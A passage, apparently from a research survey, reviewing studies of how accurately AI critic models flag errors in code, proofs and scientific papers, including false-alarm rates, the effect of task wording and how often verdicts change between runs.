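Across all 12 models, false alarms were 5.5 times as common as missed errors, which agrees with Jin and Chen's finding that models tend to reject correct code. But Gemini 3.1 Pro missed fewer than 1 per cent of the faulty modules while missing about half of the faulty proofs. A critic's tendency to accept or reject therefore doesn't carry over from one kind of work to another, and a developer has to measure it for each kind.

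The modules had at most 134 lines, and the results of *PROBE* suggest that larger projects are much harder. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tests review over several rounds of changes. In its tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were fairly balanced, while Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 raised few objections and missed many defects.

Critics of scientific papers find many planted errors but still overlook omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were all deletions of information rather than inserted mistakes. The study did not measure false alarms, so a system could have done well partly by flagging passages indiscriminately. Research mathematics is harder to check. Barkallah and colleagues tested verifiers on papers whose authors had later corrected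 an error, and the verifiers missed about 40 per cent of the errors even after eight runs.

Some older tests no longer distinguish between strong critics. By 2025, gpt-oss-120b agreed with 87.7 per cent of the human labels in the Open Proof Corpus test set, while the human graders were only about 90.4 per cent accurate. A better critic could hardly score higher, because many of its remaining apparent errors would be mistakes in the labels. ProcessBench has a similar limitation because two of its four sources are GSM8K and MATH, whose problems current models solve almost perfectly. A critic can find the mistake in a solution much more easily when it can readily solve the problem itself.

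SPOT, a collection of real errors in published papers, is partly solved. When it appeared in 2025, the best result was 21.1 per cent of errors found, according to Dong. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reported that a single model call found more than half of the 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the full collection also contains many errors in figures.

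### An audit of scientific code

Dong's study of scientific programs shows how much a critic's error rates can depend on the task description. A model wrote the programs to solve problems from SciCode, a benchmark that divides research problems from 16 fields into steps and tests each step numerically. In the study, 81 programs failed their tests and 150 passed. An auditor model from another company read each program eight times without seeing the tests, and Dong counted a program as flagged if any reading found a fault serious enough to block it.

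At first, the task description opened with the whole research problem, although each program had to carry out only one step. The auditor flagged 87.7 per cent of the faulty programs but also 68.7 per cent of the correct ones. It sometimes objected that the program did not solve the whole problem. Dong then rewrote the description to name the step as the thing to deliver, and moved the larger problem to the end as background. On the same programs, the auditor then flagged 72.8 per cent of the faulty ones and 36.0 per cent of the correct ones.

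The new description was better for most purposes, but the auditor still flagged too many correct programs to be used without a further check. If one program in ten were faulty, the new description would raise the share of flags that were right only from 12 to 18 per cent. With a single reading instead of eight, the auditor caught 61.7 per cent of faulty programs and flagged 19.8 per cent of correct ones, so about 26 per cent of its flags would be right at the same fault rate. Some programs may also be wrongly labelled as faulty, because an expert review found that certain SciCode tests reject correct solutions.

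Changing which findings count as a flag can reverse the ranking of two critics. On general-purpose code, Dong compared the usual auditor with a stronger model from the same company as the model that wrote the programs. When only blocking faults counted, the usual auditor caught 30.0 per cent of the faulty programs and the stronger model caught 3.6 per cent. When any finding counted, the figures were 34.5 and 59.1 per cent. The stronger model reported problems in more of the faulty programs but rarely rated them as blocking. Its false-alarm rate also rose under the looser rule, from 3.3 to 34.0 per cent.

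A better score for the critic doesn't guarantee better work from the peer agent. Dong added one sentence telling the auditor to look for what the visible tests did not cover. The auditor then flagged 25 of 56 faulty programs in a single reading, up from 10. After one revision, however, the share of programs that passed the hidden tests rose by only 5.4 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers need to measure both whether the critic finds errors and whether anybody can use its findings.

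### Running the same critic again

A critic may give a different verdict on the same work when it is run again, even at temperature 0. Ayyagari had four judge models compare pairs of answers ten times each, with the same model version and input. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts had a flip rate of 4.9 per cent between runs. The changes were concentrated in close cases. Among items whose verdict changed at least once, the flip rate was about 40 per cent, which implies that these made up roughly one item in eight.

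Judges differed greatly in stability. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 per cent of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, while the highest rate for any judge was 9.7 per cent. Ayyagari suspects the changes come from small rounding differences that depend on how a cloud service groups requests and which hardware it uses. These judges chose between two answers, so a critic that checks a single message may be more or less stable than they were.

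For Gemini 2.5 Pro, most of this variation averaged out over a whole benchmark, and the leading models were the same in all ten runs. Averaging doesn't help a critic in a working system, because it can send back a sound message or let a faulty one through if even one verdict changes.

A critic can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Mahmud ran three models five times on each module with some randomness, and 93 to 94 per cent of modules received five identical verdicts. Taking the majority verdict did not improve accuracy, because the models usually repeated their mistakes. Dong's auditor was much less consistent on general-purpose code. One reading caught 10.7 per cent of the faulty programs on average, and eight readings together caught 30.0 per cent.

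Ayyagari recommends doing at least five runs and publishing a range for the flip rate. For a critic, it also helps to count changed verdicts separately for sound and faulty work. If most changes are on faulty work, more readings may catch more errors, but changes on sound work mean that each extra reading could raise a false alarm.
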